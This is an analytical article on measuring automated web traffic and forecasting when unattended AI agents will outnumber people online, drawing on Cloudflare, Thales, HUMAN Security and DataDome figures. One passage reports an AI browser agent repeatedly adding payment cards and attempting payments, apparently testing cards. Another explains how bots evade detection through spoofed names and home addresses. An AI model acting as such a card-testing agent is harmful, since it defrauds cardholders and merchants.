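# Forecasting When Unattended AI Agents Will Outnumber People Online

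## What it means for agents to outnumber people online

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding a pair of running shoes below a set price and ordering them. Agents do much of this work on the web, and some do it unattended, with no person at the screen. Whether and when unattended agents will outnumber people online depends on what is counted. Web requests, running programs, accounts and payments are all reasonable units, but they can give very different totals. Many of the figures people cite also cover more than agents, so the terms need to be defined first.

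### Bots, crawlers, fetchers and agents

A request is one message from a client (the program doing the asking) to a server, for a page, an image, a script or a piece of data. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for these messages, defines a "user agent" as any program that starts a request, and its examples include light bulbs, billboard screens and scales as well as browsers. The term is older than AI agents and isn't specific to them, although the W3C TAG, a group that advises on the web's architecture, now lists generative AI systems among possible user agents.

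A bot is any software that sends requests to websites without a person making each one, such as a program that checks every five minutes whether a shop's site is still up. A crawler is a bot that collects pages in bulk, for a search index or to train AI models. Googlebot, for example, reads a family's blog so that the blog can appear in search results. A user-action fetcher is a bot that fetches a page live because someone asked a chatbot a question. Google says a fetcher typically makes a single request on a user's behalf. OpenAI runs both kinds of bot. GPTBot gathers pages that may be used for training, while ChatGPT-User might visit a restaurant's page when someone asks ChatGPT about its opening hours.

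An agent takes a series of steps and chooses each one based on the result of the last, which is why the shoe-buying program counts as an agent. The boundary is vague, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that no agreed definition exists. It worked with "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". An agentic browser is a web browser that an AI model operates, either on the user's device or in the cloud. If someone asks it to renew a library loan, it finds the page and clicks the button. On March 20, 2026, Google added Google-Agent, the name for its cloud-hosted agents, to its public list of user-triggered fetchers, according to PPC Land's *Google agent joins the crawler list* (2026). Google groups programs on that list by who triggers them, so a program that fetches a link preview for a chat message appears under the same heading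 as an agent that can act on a website.

Others use the words even more loosely. Matthew Prince is chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them bot detection. When he announced in June 2026 that bots had passed humans, he added that bot, crawler and agent all mean the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. Dhir's draft for a web standard, *HTTP Agent Profile*, also counts crawlers and simple scripts as agents. Merging the terms can make press coverage misleading. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, describes traffic from bots of every kind as agent traffic.

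### Who is watching

"Unattended" is a matter of degree. Four degrees are enough for counting:

1. a person approves each step;
2. a person watches and can interrupt;
3. a person sees only the result;
4. nobody looks.

An agent is unattended when a person sees only its result or when nobody looks at all.

Engineers have graded automation this way for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who name five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the role is a design choice, they vary it while keeping the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator does the research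 while the agent suggests search queries. An observer receives a finished report from the agent and has a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from ability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It would count as one unattended agent, and so would an agent that manages a company's purchasing, so a headcount doesn't measure how much the agents can do.

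Their scale grades what a design allows, whereas the four degrees above grade what a person does, and the two can differ. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is hardly paying attention, a danger that Feng and colleagues themselves raise. The role names also vary in meaning between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one scale on which the AI is the "consultant" and another on which the user is. From here on, "operator" has a different, everyday meaning: the company or person that runs an agent and can stop it.

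Usage data show that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns among experienced users compared with 5% among new ones. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption proves attention only in the turn where it happens. For the other 91% or so of experienced users' turns, the data don't show whether the user was watching and saw no need to interrupt or wasn't watching at all.

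Attendance can also change partway through a visit. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe Cloudflare's "hybrid" sessions, in which a shopper browses a store and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant. Websites have no standard way to tell when the person left. The IETF also lets a user's preselected settings count as the user's "confirmation" of an automated action.

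Payments are better documented. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees and approves the final basket. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves constraints beforehand, and the agent later signs for a basket that fits them. In one worked case in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the user leaves the session before the agent has put anything in the basket. Different keys sign in the two modes, so the payment carries evidence of whether a person approved that particular purchase.

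### One household, seven counts

Ana and Tom, an invented couple, keep a blog and use two agents. Over a thirty-day month, each of them goes online five times a day and opens ten pages each time. Ana's shopping agent runs ten errands that month and reads 150 pages on each, while she watches and approves any purchase. Tom's scheduled agent runs at three every morning, reads 100 pages of flat listings and emails him a digest. A search company's crawler visits the blog once a day and collects 20 pages. Every page that Ana or Tom opens also loads 40 other files, such as images and scripts, while the agents and the crawler download only the text.

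| Count for the month | Two people | Two agents | Crawler | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages requested | 3,000 | 4,500 | 600 | 56% |
| All requests | 123,000 | 4,500 | 600 | 3.5% |
| Data moved (gigabytes) | 200 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Hours online or running | 240 | 5 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Accounts | 60 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Payments, by number | 34 | 6 | 0 | 15% |
| Payments, by value | $2,820 | $180 | 0 | 6% |

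The agents make a clear majority of the page requests but account for very little of the data moved, nearly all of which is the couple's video. The two measures can easily differ this much because, as Cloudflare points out, one request may return a single-pixel image and another a software package of several gigabytes. Tom's is the only agent that appears in the account row, because it has its own email address, while the shopping agent signs in as Ana.

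Ana watches her agent, so only Tom's is unattended, and it accounts for 37% of the pages and none of the payments. For six minutes at three in the morning, it is the only thing in the household online, so the unattended share of running actors is 100%. A count of running agents therefore needs to be averaged over the day.

The result in the second row would reverse if both agents drove full browsers and loaded all 40 extra files with every page. They would then make 184,500 requests, and their share of all requests would rise from 3.5% to 60%, though they would run the same errands and read the same pages.

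Real traffic shows a similar gap between bots' share of requests for web pages (the HTML share) and their share of all requests a network handles (the all-request share). The main bot-against-human chart on Cloudflare Radar's *Traffic Worldwide*, the company's public statistics page, shows the HTML share, which passed half in June 2026. The all-request share for the second quarter of that year was 33.21%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which used Radar's data. Another chart, on Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, is labelled "bot vs. human HTTP requests" with no mention of a filter, so citing "Radar" without naming the chart doesn't make clear which requests were counted. Cloudflare (2026) added a menu in May that lets anyone see the split for images, video, data or scripts alone.

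### From requests to actors

Three quantities multiply to give the number of requests:

requests = actors × tasks per actor × requests per task

Ana and Tom each do 150 tasks and read 10 pages per task, so together they read 2 × 150 × 10 = 3,000 pages. Tom's agent does 30 tasks and reads 100 pages per task, which is also 3,000 pages. The agent does a fifth as many tasks as either person but reads ten times as many pages on each, so it matches the two of them combined.

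Dividing the agents' line by the people's line gives the general rule. Agents make more requests than people when

(agents ÷ people) × (ratio of tasks per actor) × (ratio of requests per task) > 1

A traffic measurement gives only the number of agents multiplied by the average number of requests each makes. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes Sandi Besen, an IBM researcher, who estimates that one question to a research agent sets off about 20 searches. If a person would have made one search, and each agent takes on as many tasks as each person, then agents make as many requests as people when there is one agent for every 20 people, or under 5% of the total. At a thousand to one, a ratio that some in the industry claim for sites visited, one agent per thousand people would be enough. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents, bots surpass humans in traffic online, Cloudfare says* presented a share of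 traffic under the words "AI bots outnumber humans online" without adjusting for requests per agent.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A billion agents that each looked at one page a day would outnumber a great many people but account for very little of the traffic.

Counting actors directly requires deciding what counts as one actor. Google's crawlers run on thousands of machines at once, and an agent can hand parts of its job to other agents. Anthropic receives the requests that its customers' agents send to its models but can't reliably group them into sessions. The most workable rule is to count one running agent for each task that a person or a schedule has started, without counting its helpers separately. This undercounts large teams of agents, but counting helpers separately would let an operator multiply the agent population by splitting the same work into smaller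 pieces.

### Four questions that data can settle

The question of when unattended agents will outnumber people online can now become four questions, each with a closing date. The answer to each is the first period in which a share passes one half.

| Question | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Requests classed as likely automated, all content types | Those plus requests classed as likely human | Cloudflare Radar's bot-class data, with no content filter | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
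| Running agents | Average number of unattended agents running at one moment | That number plus the average number of people online at one moment | Model developers' published session counts and running times; the International Telecommunication Union's count of internet users, at four hours online a day each | Calendar year 2028 |
| Accounts | Active accounts that a platform attributes to agents | All active accounts on that platform | The platform's own report, for any service with at least 100 million active accounts | December 2028 |
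| Payments | Online payments in which the agent, with no person present, approved the purchase | All online payments on the same network | Totals that a card network or payment processor publishes from markers such as AP2's | Calendar year 2028 |

The question about requests is the easiest to settle, because Cloudflare's *HTTP requests* documents the two classes and anyone can query them. However, those classes don't separate agents from other bots, so they give only an upper limit on the agents' share. If bots make less than half of all requests, so do agents, leaving aside any agents that Cloudflare mistakes for people. A bot majority wouldn't show whether agents alone make more than half.

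Any published total of running agents will be too low, because each developer sees only its own traffic, and sees that imperfectly. A total above the number of people online would therefore show that agents outnumber people, but a lower total would not settle the question. The figure of four hours a day is a convention, and anyone who prefers another should choose it before looking at the data.

The accounts and payments questions depend on companies choosing to publish data. If none has done so by mid-2029, both questions should be resolved as "unsettled". Payments should also be measured by value, because agents that mostly buy cheap things could make more than half of all purchases while handling little of the money. AP2's marker may spread, since work on the standard is moving to its working groups in FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards.

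All four questions should keep the definitions in force in December 2026, even if the sources later change their labels. Cloudflare, for example, had a "signed agent" class for agents that prove who runs them by attaching a cryptographic signature to their requests. On July 1, 2026, it retired the class and relabeled its members "intermediary", so a forecast that depended on the old class would have lost its data that day.

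## How automated web traffic is counted

Most counts of web requests come from companies that sit between websites and their visitors. Such a company sees every request sent to its customers' sites but has to infer from clues who or what sent it. Cloudflare publishes the main steps of its method.

### From a request to a label

Suppose Tom, from the household above, runs his flat-hunting agent on his home computer, and the property site uses Cloudflare. When the agent requests a listing at three in the morning, the request reaches Cloudflare before it reaches the site.

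The simplest clue to whether a request is automated is its user-agent string, a line in which the client gives its name. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses "GPTBot". But a client can also give another program's name. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, found in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that a significant portion of requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. A crawler's name is therefore good evidence that a request is automated, because few people pretend to be crawlers, but weak evidence of whose crawler it is.

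Addresses help with that. Cloudflare gives a bot "verified" status if its requests come from network addresses known to be its operator's, or if they carry a cryptographic signature. Googlebot is easy to confirm this way. One block of 4,096 addresses that it uses sent more requests than any other block of that size (Cloudflare, 2025). Tom's agent has an ordinary home address, which is not evidence either way. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, an announcement on Cloudflare's blog, describes attackers who exploit this by sending only a few requests through each of a large number of home connections.

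Cloudflare then looks at how the client behaves and turns the evidence into a score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Cloudflare's *Bot scores* lists several detection engines that contribute:

- A database of known patterns gives a matching request a score of 1, or sometimes 29 while Cloudflare checks whether the pattern also catches other traffic.
- A machine-learning model produces most scores from 2 to 99. It takes in the request's headers, the course of the session and signals from the browser, and estimates the probability that the client is human.
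- A small script, which site owners can switch off, looks for browsers that run under software control with no visible window.
- An optional engine compares each request with the site's normal traffic.

A cookie also lets Cloudflare judge a user's requests together, so it doesn't label a person a bot because of one odd click. Tom's agent reads 100 listings in six minutes and never runs the script, so it might score 3. If it used a normal browser at a human pace, it might score 45.

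In the last step, Radar counts requests with scores of 1 to 29 as automated and those with scores of 30 to 99 as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. Requests that Cloudflare never evaluated get a zero and belong to neither class. A request that scores 30 adds as much to the human total as one that scores 99. If the score were the model's estimate of the percentage chance that a person sent the request, a request with only a 35% chance would still count as human.

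That leniency is probably deliberate. Pope writes that customers can tolerate an occasional missed bot, but that turning away a real visitor is a worse mistake. Radar's statistics come from the same scores, and a system tuned to avoid blocking real visitors will tend to undercount bots.

### What the companies report

Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) has the longest series of bot traffic figures, which the press often attributes to Imperva, a company Thales owns. The data come from web traffic Thales observes while protecting its customers' sites. Bots made up 53% of that traffic in 2025. Thales classed 40% of the total as "bad" bots, such as scrapers and password-guessing tools, and 13% as harmless ones, such as search engines and AI crawlers.

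| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' share, Thales | 46% | 39% | 42% | 38% | 37% | 41% | 42% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 53% |

In the Thales series, the human share of web traffic rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 before it began to fall, although Thales describes a steady decline. Bots matched people in 2023 and made up a majority of traffic in 2024. Wheatley writes that ordinary bots such as search crawlers overtook people more than a decade ago, but gives no figure, and the Thales series doesn't go back far enough to test the claim.

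HUMAN Security mainly reports growth rates. Among its customers, automated traffic grew 23.51% in 2025 and human traffic grew 3.10%. The company presents this as growth "across the internet", although it acknowledges in its statement of limitations that the data cover only what its platform observed. The best available figure for the automated share of traffic is a remark by Solomon, a HUMAN Security executive, who said that about half of the traffic the company sees is no longer human, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). If bots produced exactly half of that traffic in 2025, the two growth rates imply that they produced about 45.5% in 2024.

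In Cloudflare's data, bots made 57.5% of HTML requests in early June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. Across all requests Cloudflare counted, the bot share was 35.49% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker.

| Source | Requests covered | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Radar, HTML share | Web pages on Cloudflare's network | Early June 2026 | 57.5% |
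| Cloudflare Radar, all-request share | Everything on Cloudflare's network | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Thales | Web traffic that Thales observes | 2025 | 53% |
| MediaPost, quoting HUMAN Security | Traffic that HUMAN Security sees | Stated in 2026 | About 50% |

Fastly and Akamai, two other large networks, use different methods. AI CERTs reports that Fastly inspects requests as they arrive at its delivery network, while Akamai combines its network's logs with data from customers' applications. A bot share from either would cover different traffic from the series above, so it couldn't simply extend one of them.

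TechnologyChecker attributes the gap between Cloudflare's 35% and the security companies' roughly 50% to the fact that those companies guard login pages, checkouts and other places that attract bots. This explanation is sensible but incomplete, because Cloudflare's own share for HTML requests is higher than either security company's figure. The type of request matters at least as much as the choice of customers. Radar's focus on HTML makes its percentages look higher, not lower than others' as AI CERTs suggests.

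### The June 2026 announcement

In March 2026, Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, predicted at the SXSW conference that bot traffic would exceed human traffic by 2027. Slashdot's *Online Bot Traffic Will Exceed Human Traffic By 2027, Cloudflare CEO Says* quotes his reasoning that a person shopping for a digital camera might visit five sites, while an agent doing the same job might visit 5,000. The OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, recorded a narrower version of the prediction, in which traffic from AI bots alone would exceed human traffic.

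On June 3, Prince announced that bots had passed humans online "for the first time in the Internet's history". "Welp, that happened faster than I predicted", he wrote on X (Hello Partner, 2026). He had first expected the crossover at the end of 2027 and then in early 2027, but said agentic traffic was growing very fast. In a second post he called the data "a bit messy", according to Wheatley. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* put the bots' share at around 56%, with readings as high as 62% in the preceding week, and reported that Prince said the change had happened over the last few months.

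Prince's post left out that the chart covered only web pages. Over the whole of June, bots made 34.79% of all requests on the same network, so people still made nearly twice as many requests as bots.

The words "for the first time" are harder to defend. Cloudflare's review of 2025 split HTML requests between people, Googlebot, AI bots and all other bots. PPC Land reported that people made 43.5% of these requests on average that year, which leaves about 56.5% for bots, only one point below the figure Prince announced six months later. In the first days of June 2025, the share from "other bots" alone was 25 percentage points higher than the share from people. Even if Googlebot and the AI bots sent nothing, people made at most 37.5% of HTML requests and bots at least 62.5%. By December 2 the gap had narrowed to 53% for bots and 47% for people.

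This comparison works only if the review and the June chart measured the same thing. Both cover Cloudflare's network, and Affiverse quotes the June chart's label as covering requests "to HTML content", which nearly matches the review's description of its own analysis. But the review doesn't state which score, if any, separated people from bots. Cloudflare also made version 9 of its detection model the default in May 2025, so even the 2025 average mixes the output of two models. A one-point difference between 2025 and June 2026 therefore means very little. However, a different cut-off would have had to reclassify a lot of traffic to erase the bots' 13-point majority in the 2025 average, so bots almost certainly made most of Cloudflare's HTML requests that year. People may have regained a majority for some weeks between December and June, which would fit Prince's remark about the last few months,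 but June would then be a return to the bot majority of 2025.

Prince's prediction also makes more sense if it refers to all requests. When he spoke in March, bots made 30.66% of all requests, and a crossover in 2027 was a bold but meaningful forecast. For HTML requests, the crossover would already have happened. If the prediction refers to all requests, it hasn't come true yet.

People soon confused the two measures. FlowingData (2026) compared the share Prince announced with a share of 30% nine months earlier and asked whether it would reach 90% the next year. The 30% matches the all-request share for September 2025, which was 29.35%. That share rose about five points over the nine months, to 34.79%, not the 27 points the comparison implied. The mistake was easy to make because as recently as December 2025 Cloudflare had described the shares on Radar as covering all types of content.

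### What the critics got right

Critics attacked the announcement from opposite sides. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* argues that online traffic is still about two-thirds human, that an "All" option on Cloudflare's own page shows this, and that Prince had a commercial interest because Cloudflare offers websites a way to charge crawlers. It also disputes that agents caused the rise. Whether they did depends on what the bot traffic is made of. The two-thirds figure is correct, but a commercial interest isn't enough to show that Prince meant to deceive, particularly when the chart's label stated the restriction that his own post omitted.

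Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* claims that the true share is higher. Its best argument is that Cloudflare counts bots that imitate ordinary browsers as human. It also correctly notes that Cloudflare can't see most private server logs or any site outside its network, but the sites Cloudflare doesn't see could have fewer bots as easily as more, so this doesn't show whether the 57% figure is too high or too low. Botcrawl sells traffic monitoring, so it has a commercial interest of its own.

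In IBM's account of a podcast discussion, IBM engineer Rynne Whitnah said that Google stores copies of some pages and serves them itself, which probably lowers the human figure. A person who reads such a copy may never send a request to the original site. Her colleague Sandi Besen mentioned that many documentation sites now offer a plain text file for AI models. If an agent reads that file instead of the page, the HTML count misses it and understates automated traffic instead.

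There is still a good case for the HTML share, because it comes closest to counting pages read. If a designer adds ten images to a page, each human reader counts for more in the all-request share, though nobody has read anything more. Affiverse adds that marketers have a practical reason to care, because page requests are close to the figures they use to judge whether a campaign is working.

The weakness of the HTML share is that people now do much online without requesting new pages. Someone who scrolls through a social feed for an hour may load one HTML page and then hundreds of pieces of data, and someone who uses the phone app may load no HTML at all. The all-request share includes this activity. The HTML share is the better measure for a publisher who wants to know who is reading its articles, while the all-request share is more useful to a company that pays for servers.

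### How 57.5% and 35% fit together

The two June figures are consistent if people send more requests of other kinds for each page they ask for. The calculation is easiest with ratios of bots to people:

bots ÷ people, HTML requests = 57.5 ÷ 42.5 = 1.35

bots ÷ people, all requests = 34.8 ÷ 65.2 = 0.53

People sent about 2.5 times as many total requests per page request as bots did (1.35 ÷ 0.53). Part of the difference comes from pages that load images and scripts, and part from apps that never request a page.

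In Ana and Tom's household the same ratio was 41, because only the people's browsers loaded extra files. A ratio of only 2.5 shows that real bots do far more than download text. Some run full browsers, and many send requests to the data interfaces behind apps. One of Google's busier bots in 2025 fetched the images inside people's emails.

The ratio varies by place and seems to have fallen over time. In Singapore, where data centers send much of the traffic, bots made 76.3% of HTML requests on June 8, according to Hello Partner, and 76.6% of all requests a week or two later, according to TechnologyChecker, so the ratio there was about 1. The worldwide ratio was roughly 3 in mid-2025, based on that year's average for HTML requests and a bot share of about 30% of all requests. Bots' share of all requests has since risen by about five points while their share of HTML requests has hardly changed,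 which suggests that most of the recent growth in bot traffic is in requests for things other than pages.

At a ratio of 2.5, bots would need to make about 71% of HTML requests before they made half of all requests. Bots have already passed half of all requests in some countries, sending 51.78% of those from the United States and 50.05% of those from Germany in the first 23 days of September 2026. These figures reflect where servers are as much as where users are, since Cloudflare traced a quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025 to Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

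### Correcting for mistaken labels

All of these shares count labels, and some labels are wrong. Two error rates determine how far the published share is from the true one. The detection rate is the fraction of bot requests that the system labels as bots, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human requests that it labels as bots by mistake. The observed share contains both the bots it catches and the people it mislabels:

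observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The observed bot share in the third quarter of 2026 was 35.5%. If Cloudflare mislabels 2% of human requests as bots and catches 85% of bot requests, the true share is 33.5 ÷ 83, or about 40%. If it instead catches 70% of bot requests, the true share is 33.5 ÷ 68, or about 49%.

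| Human requests mislabeled | 95% of bots caught | 85% of bots caught | 70% of bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 42% | 51% |
| 2% | 36% | 40% | 49% |
| 5% | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| 10% | 30% | 34% | 43% |

Plausible error rates can therefore put bots' true share of requests anywhere from 30% to 51%, a range wider than the rise in the observed share since 2025. If Cloudflare mislabeled 2% of human requests and caught fewer than 69% of bot requests, bots would already make more than half of all requests.

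The rates in the table are assumptions. Pope's announcement says Cloudflare tests each update by measuring how much known automation it catches and how often it flags a genuine visitor, but gives neither number. Even Cloudflare's internal detection figure probably overstates how much automation the system catches, because the test includes only automation that Cloudflare has already identified and leaves out any bot that passes perfectly for a person.

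Cloudflare has published an error rate for one detection rule, which looked for programs written in the language Go and also caught people behind some corporate networks. It gave the rule's false-positive rate as 0.01%, meaning that 100 real users saw a challenge page for every million bots blocked. The figure can't go into the table because it is a fraction of blocked requests, and the formula uses a fraction of all human requests. It does suggest that individual rules rarely mistake people for bots, which makes the lower rows of the table less likely than the upper ones.

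The true all-request share is probably above 35.5%, since the system errs toward missing bots rather than blocking people, but how far above is a guess. Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) that there are "a lot of missing pieces of information" but that the observed data point to more bot activity. The upward trend is more reliable than the estimated share, though it depends on error rates staying roughly constant from one period to the next.

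### The jump of September 24

The methods for counting automated traffic may have changed in late September 2026. The automated share of all requests averaged 35.16% from September 1 to 23. TechnologyChecker found that it rose from 37.60% to 39.58% in a single day, September 24, and averaged 39.63% for the rest of the month. It was still near 39.7% on October 1.

The bot share of traffic rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and the mix of devices in the bot traffic didn't change. Cloudflare had not marked any event on that date. TechnologyChecker doubts that bots in unrelated countries changed their behavior overnight and thinks Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

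If Cloudflare mislabels 2% of human requests as bot requests, improving its detection from 85% to about 90% of bot requests would produce the whole one-day step without any change in actual traffic.

Two Cloudflare updates are candidates for such a change. On August 31, the company announced that the machine-learning model behind its scores would retrain continuously instead of arriving in fixed versions. Its *Changelog* also lists Precursor, a script that monitors a visitor's behavior throughout a session and can alter the score. Neither fits perfectly. Pope says that updates roll out gradually, which should produce a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump, although the share had already begun to climb before September 24. The changelog also lists another notable change, a default that blocks AI training bots and agents on pages with ads from September 15. It applies only to new domains,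 so it could hardly have moved the worldwide share by two points in a day.

A large new group of bots could also explain the rise in the bot share from 37.60% to 39.58%. New bots alone would have to add about 3% to total requests while the human count stayed the same. A change of labels would leave the total unchanged and cut the human count by about 3%. Any large site on Cloudflare's network could look for that difference in its own logs.

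Until someone does, the quarterly figure of 35.49% is a better guide than the September one, because the last week of September added only about a third of a percentage point to it. If the higher level persists, it will affect the whole fourth-quarter figure. Continuous retraining also makes it harder to settle the question about requests by the definitions in force in December 2026, because even if Cloudflare keeps its cut-off at 30 until the end of 2028, retraining will keep changing which requests score below it.

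## How much of the automated traffic comes from agents

Bots made about 35.5% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, but agents accounted for a small share of those. Search engines, marketing tools, collectors of training data and attackers sent far more. The agents' exact share is hard to determine because companies use the word "agent" for different things and many agents look like ordinary browsers.

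### What the bots are for

Agents that drive a web browser make at most about 0.2% of bot visits in *The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, a company that tracks bots for more than 5,000 websites. That figure covers only the agents Known Agents recognizes. They aren't among the 15 busiest types of bot, and the 15th type makes 0.2% of visits. Search-engine crawlers make 22.8%, and SEO crawlers, which look for ways a site could rank higher in search results, make 19.7%. Crawlers that index pages for AI search make 12.4%, collectors of training data 10.9%, and user-action fetchers 3.8%.

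Attack tools barely appear in that index, probably because they seldom give their real names. Companies that sell bot protection see many more of them. Fastly found that unwanted bots made up 25% of traffic in the third quarter of 2025 and wanted bots only 3.56% (The Manila Times, *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says*, 2026). On the network of DataDome, another seller of bot protection, malicious bot traffic grew 124% between July 2025 and June 2026, while AI-related traffic grew 82.3% (Abu-Fadel, *DataDome says bad bot traffic rose 124%*, 2026).

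The two groups overlap, since an agent can also be an attack tool. HUMAN Security describes an AI browser agent that tried to add payment cards 11 times and to pay six times over two sessions, apparently to test which cards worked.

Cloudflare Radar splits AI crawling by the purpose each operator declares. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives these shares, retrieved on October 1, 2026:

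| Declared purpose | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.82% | 49.93% | 47.62% |
| Mixed purpose | 55.59% | 42.96% | 38.86% |
| Search | 1.32% | 4.05% | 8.26% |
| User action | 1.82% | 2.45% | 3.66% |
| Undeclared | 0.45% | 0.60% | 1.60% |

A mixed-purpose crawler collects pages for several uses at once, as Googlebot does for Google's search engine and its AI products. The percentages are shares of requests from AI crawlers whose identity Cloudflare has verified, and AI bots of all kinds sent only about a third of verified-bot requests that quarter. Requests for user action, which were 3.66% of those from verified AI crawlers, are therefore a far smaller share of all bot traffic.

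Cloudflare also relabeled past data twice in three months. The change that TechnologyChecker found in October moved requests from search to training throughout the series, which cut search's share for August 2026 from 16.45% to 8.35%. When Cloudflare introduced the series in 2025, it attributed nearly 80% of AI crawling to training. Under its current labels, training accounts for about 41% in the third quarter of that year. The October change did not affect the user-action share.

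Even so, user action is a poor measure of agent activity. Its share of AI crawling fell from 4.80% in August to 3.11% in September, just as traffic from agentic browsers was starting to grow quickly. Cloudflare's terms make the two easy to confuse. Cloudflare (2026) groups chat fetchers and browser-driving agents under "Agent" in its settings for site owners. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, use "agent traffic" for all non-human traffic on Cloudflare's network.

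### DataDome's 25 billion requests

Most of what DataDome calls "AI agent traffic" is crawling. *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (DataDome, 2026) counts Meta-ExternalAgent, which reads pages to train Meta's models, and Meta-WebIndexer, which indexes pages so that Meta's chatbot can give current answers. These two crawlers sent 12.4 billion of the nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter, or 49.7%, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026).

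Agentic browsers sent 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. If a third of the quarter's traffic came in September, those requests made up about 0.7% of what DataDome calls AI agent traffic that month.

A third of those 58.2 million requests came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8. Muse runs a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud, where it can fill in forms, book travel and buy things. DataDome counted it only from September 22, when it became fully available. Its traffic averaged about 2.2 million requests a day for the rest of September and 3.2 million a day from October 1 to 3. The other agentic browsers also contributed to the growth, more than tripling their traffic between August and September.

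DataDome also examined a sample of Muse's requests, and Pogorelec reports that 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery networks and that the traffic rose and fell over the day as human activity does, unlike a scheduled crawl. The daily pattern suggests that people start most of the tasks, but it isn't evidence that they watch them run.

In the same sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached logins, forms, shopping carts, payment pages or account creation. Forms made up 81% of these, or about 7.2% of all requests, and logins made up about 0.9% of all requests. That leaves about 0.8% for carts, payments and new accounts combined. A form can be anything from a flight search to a loan application, so the 8.9% is weak evidence that Muse was spending money.

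HUMAN Security's October figures show a similar pattern across all agents, which sent 85% of their requests to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout pages (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*).

### A factor of 80

HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew 7,851% in 2025, to about 80 times its starting volume. The company notes that the starting volume was very low.

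Even after that growth, agents generated only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. HUMAN defines AI-driven traffic as traffic from training crawlers, scrapers that feed live AI answers, and agents. Over the whole year, crawlers generated 67.5% of it and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents.

Secondary accounts use a different denominator from the report's. Solomon, the HUMAN executive, told MediaPost that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. This is inconsistent with the report's figure of 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Solomon also said bots made up about half of all traffic, so even if every bot had been an AI bot, the report's figure would equal only 0.85% of the total. The report's denominator is the better choice because the report states its categories and method.

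Agentic traffic grew unevenly in 2026. It rose 14.8% in June, declined in July, and grew 27% to a record in August, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). October's volume was about eight times August's, according to Rijo, and Muse sent 59% of it. Without Muse, October's volume would still have been about 3.3 times August's. The leading product also changed between August and October, as Perplexity's Comet browser fell from 40.7% of agentic traffic to 3.6%.

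### Does an agent visit 5,000 sites?

Prince's camera example, in which an agent visits 5,000 sites and a person visits five, was an illustration rather than a measurement. IBM's figure of about 20 searches per question is an estimate. Cloudflare, DataDome and HUMAN Security count requests rather than tasks, so their published figures don't show how many requests an agent makes per task. The developers who run the agents could calculate that from their own logs.

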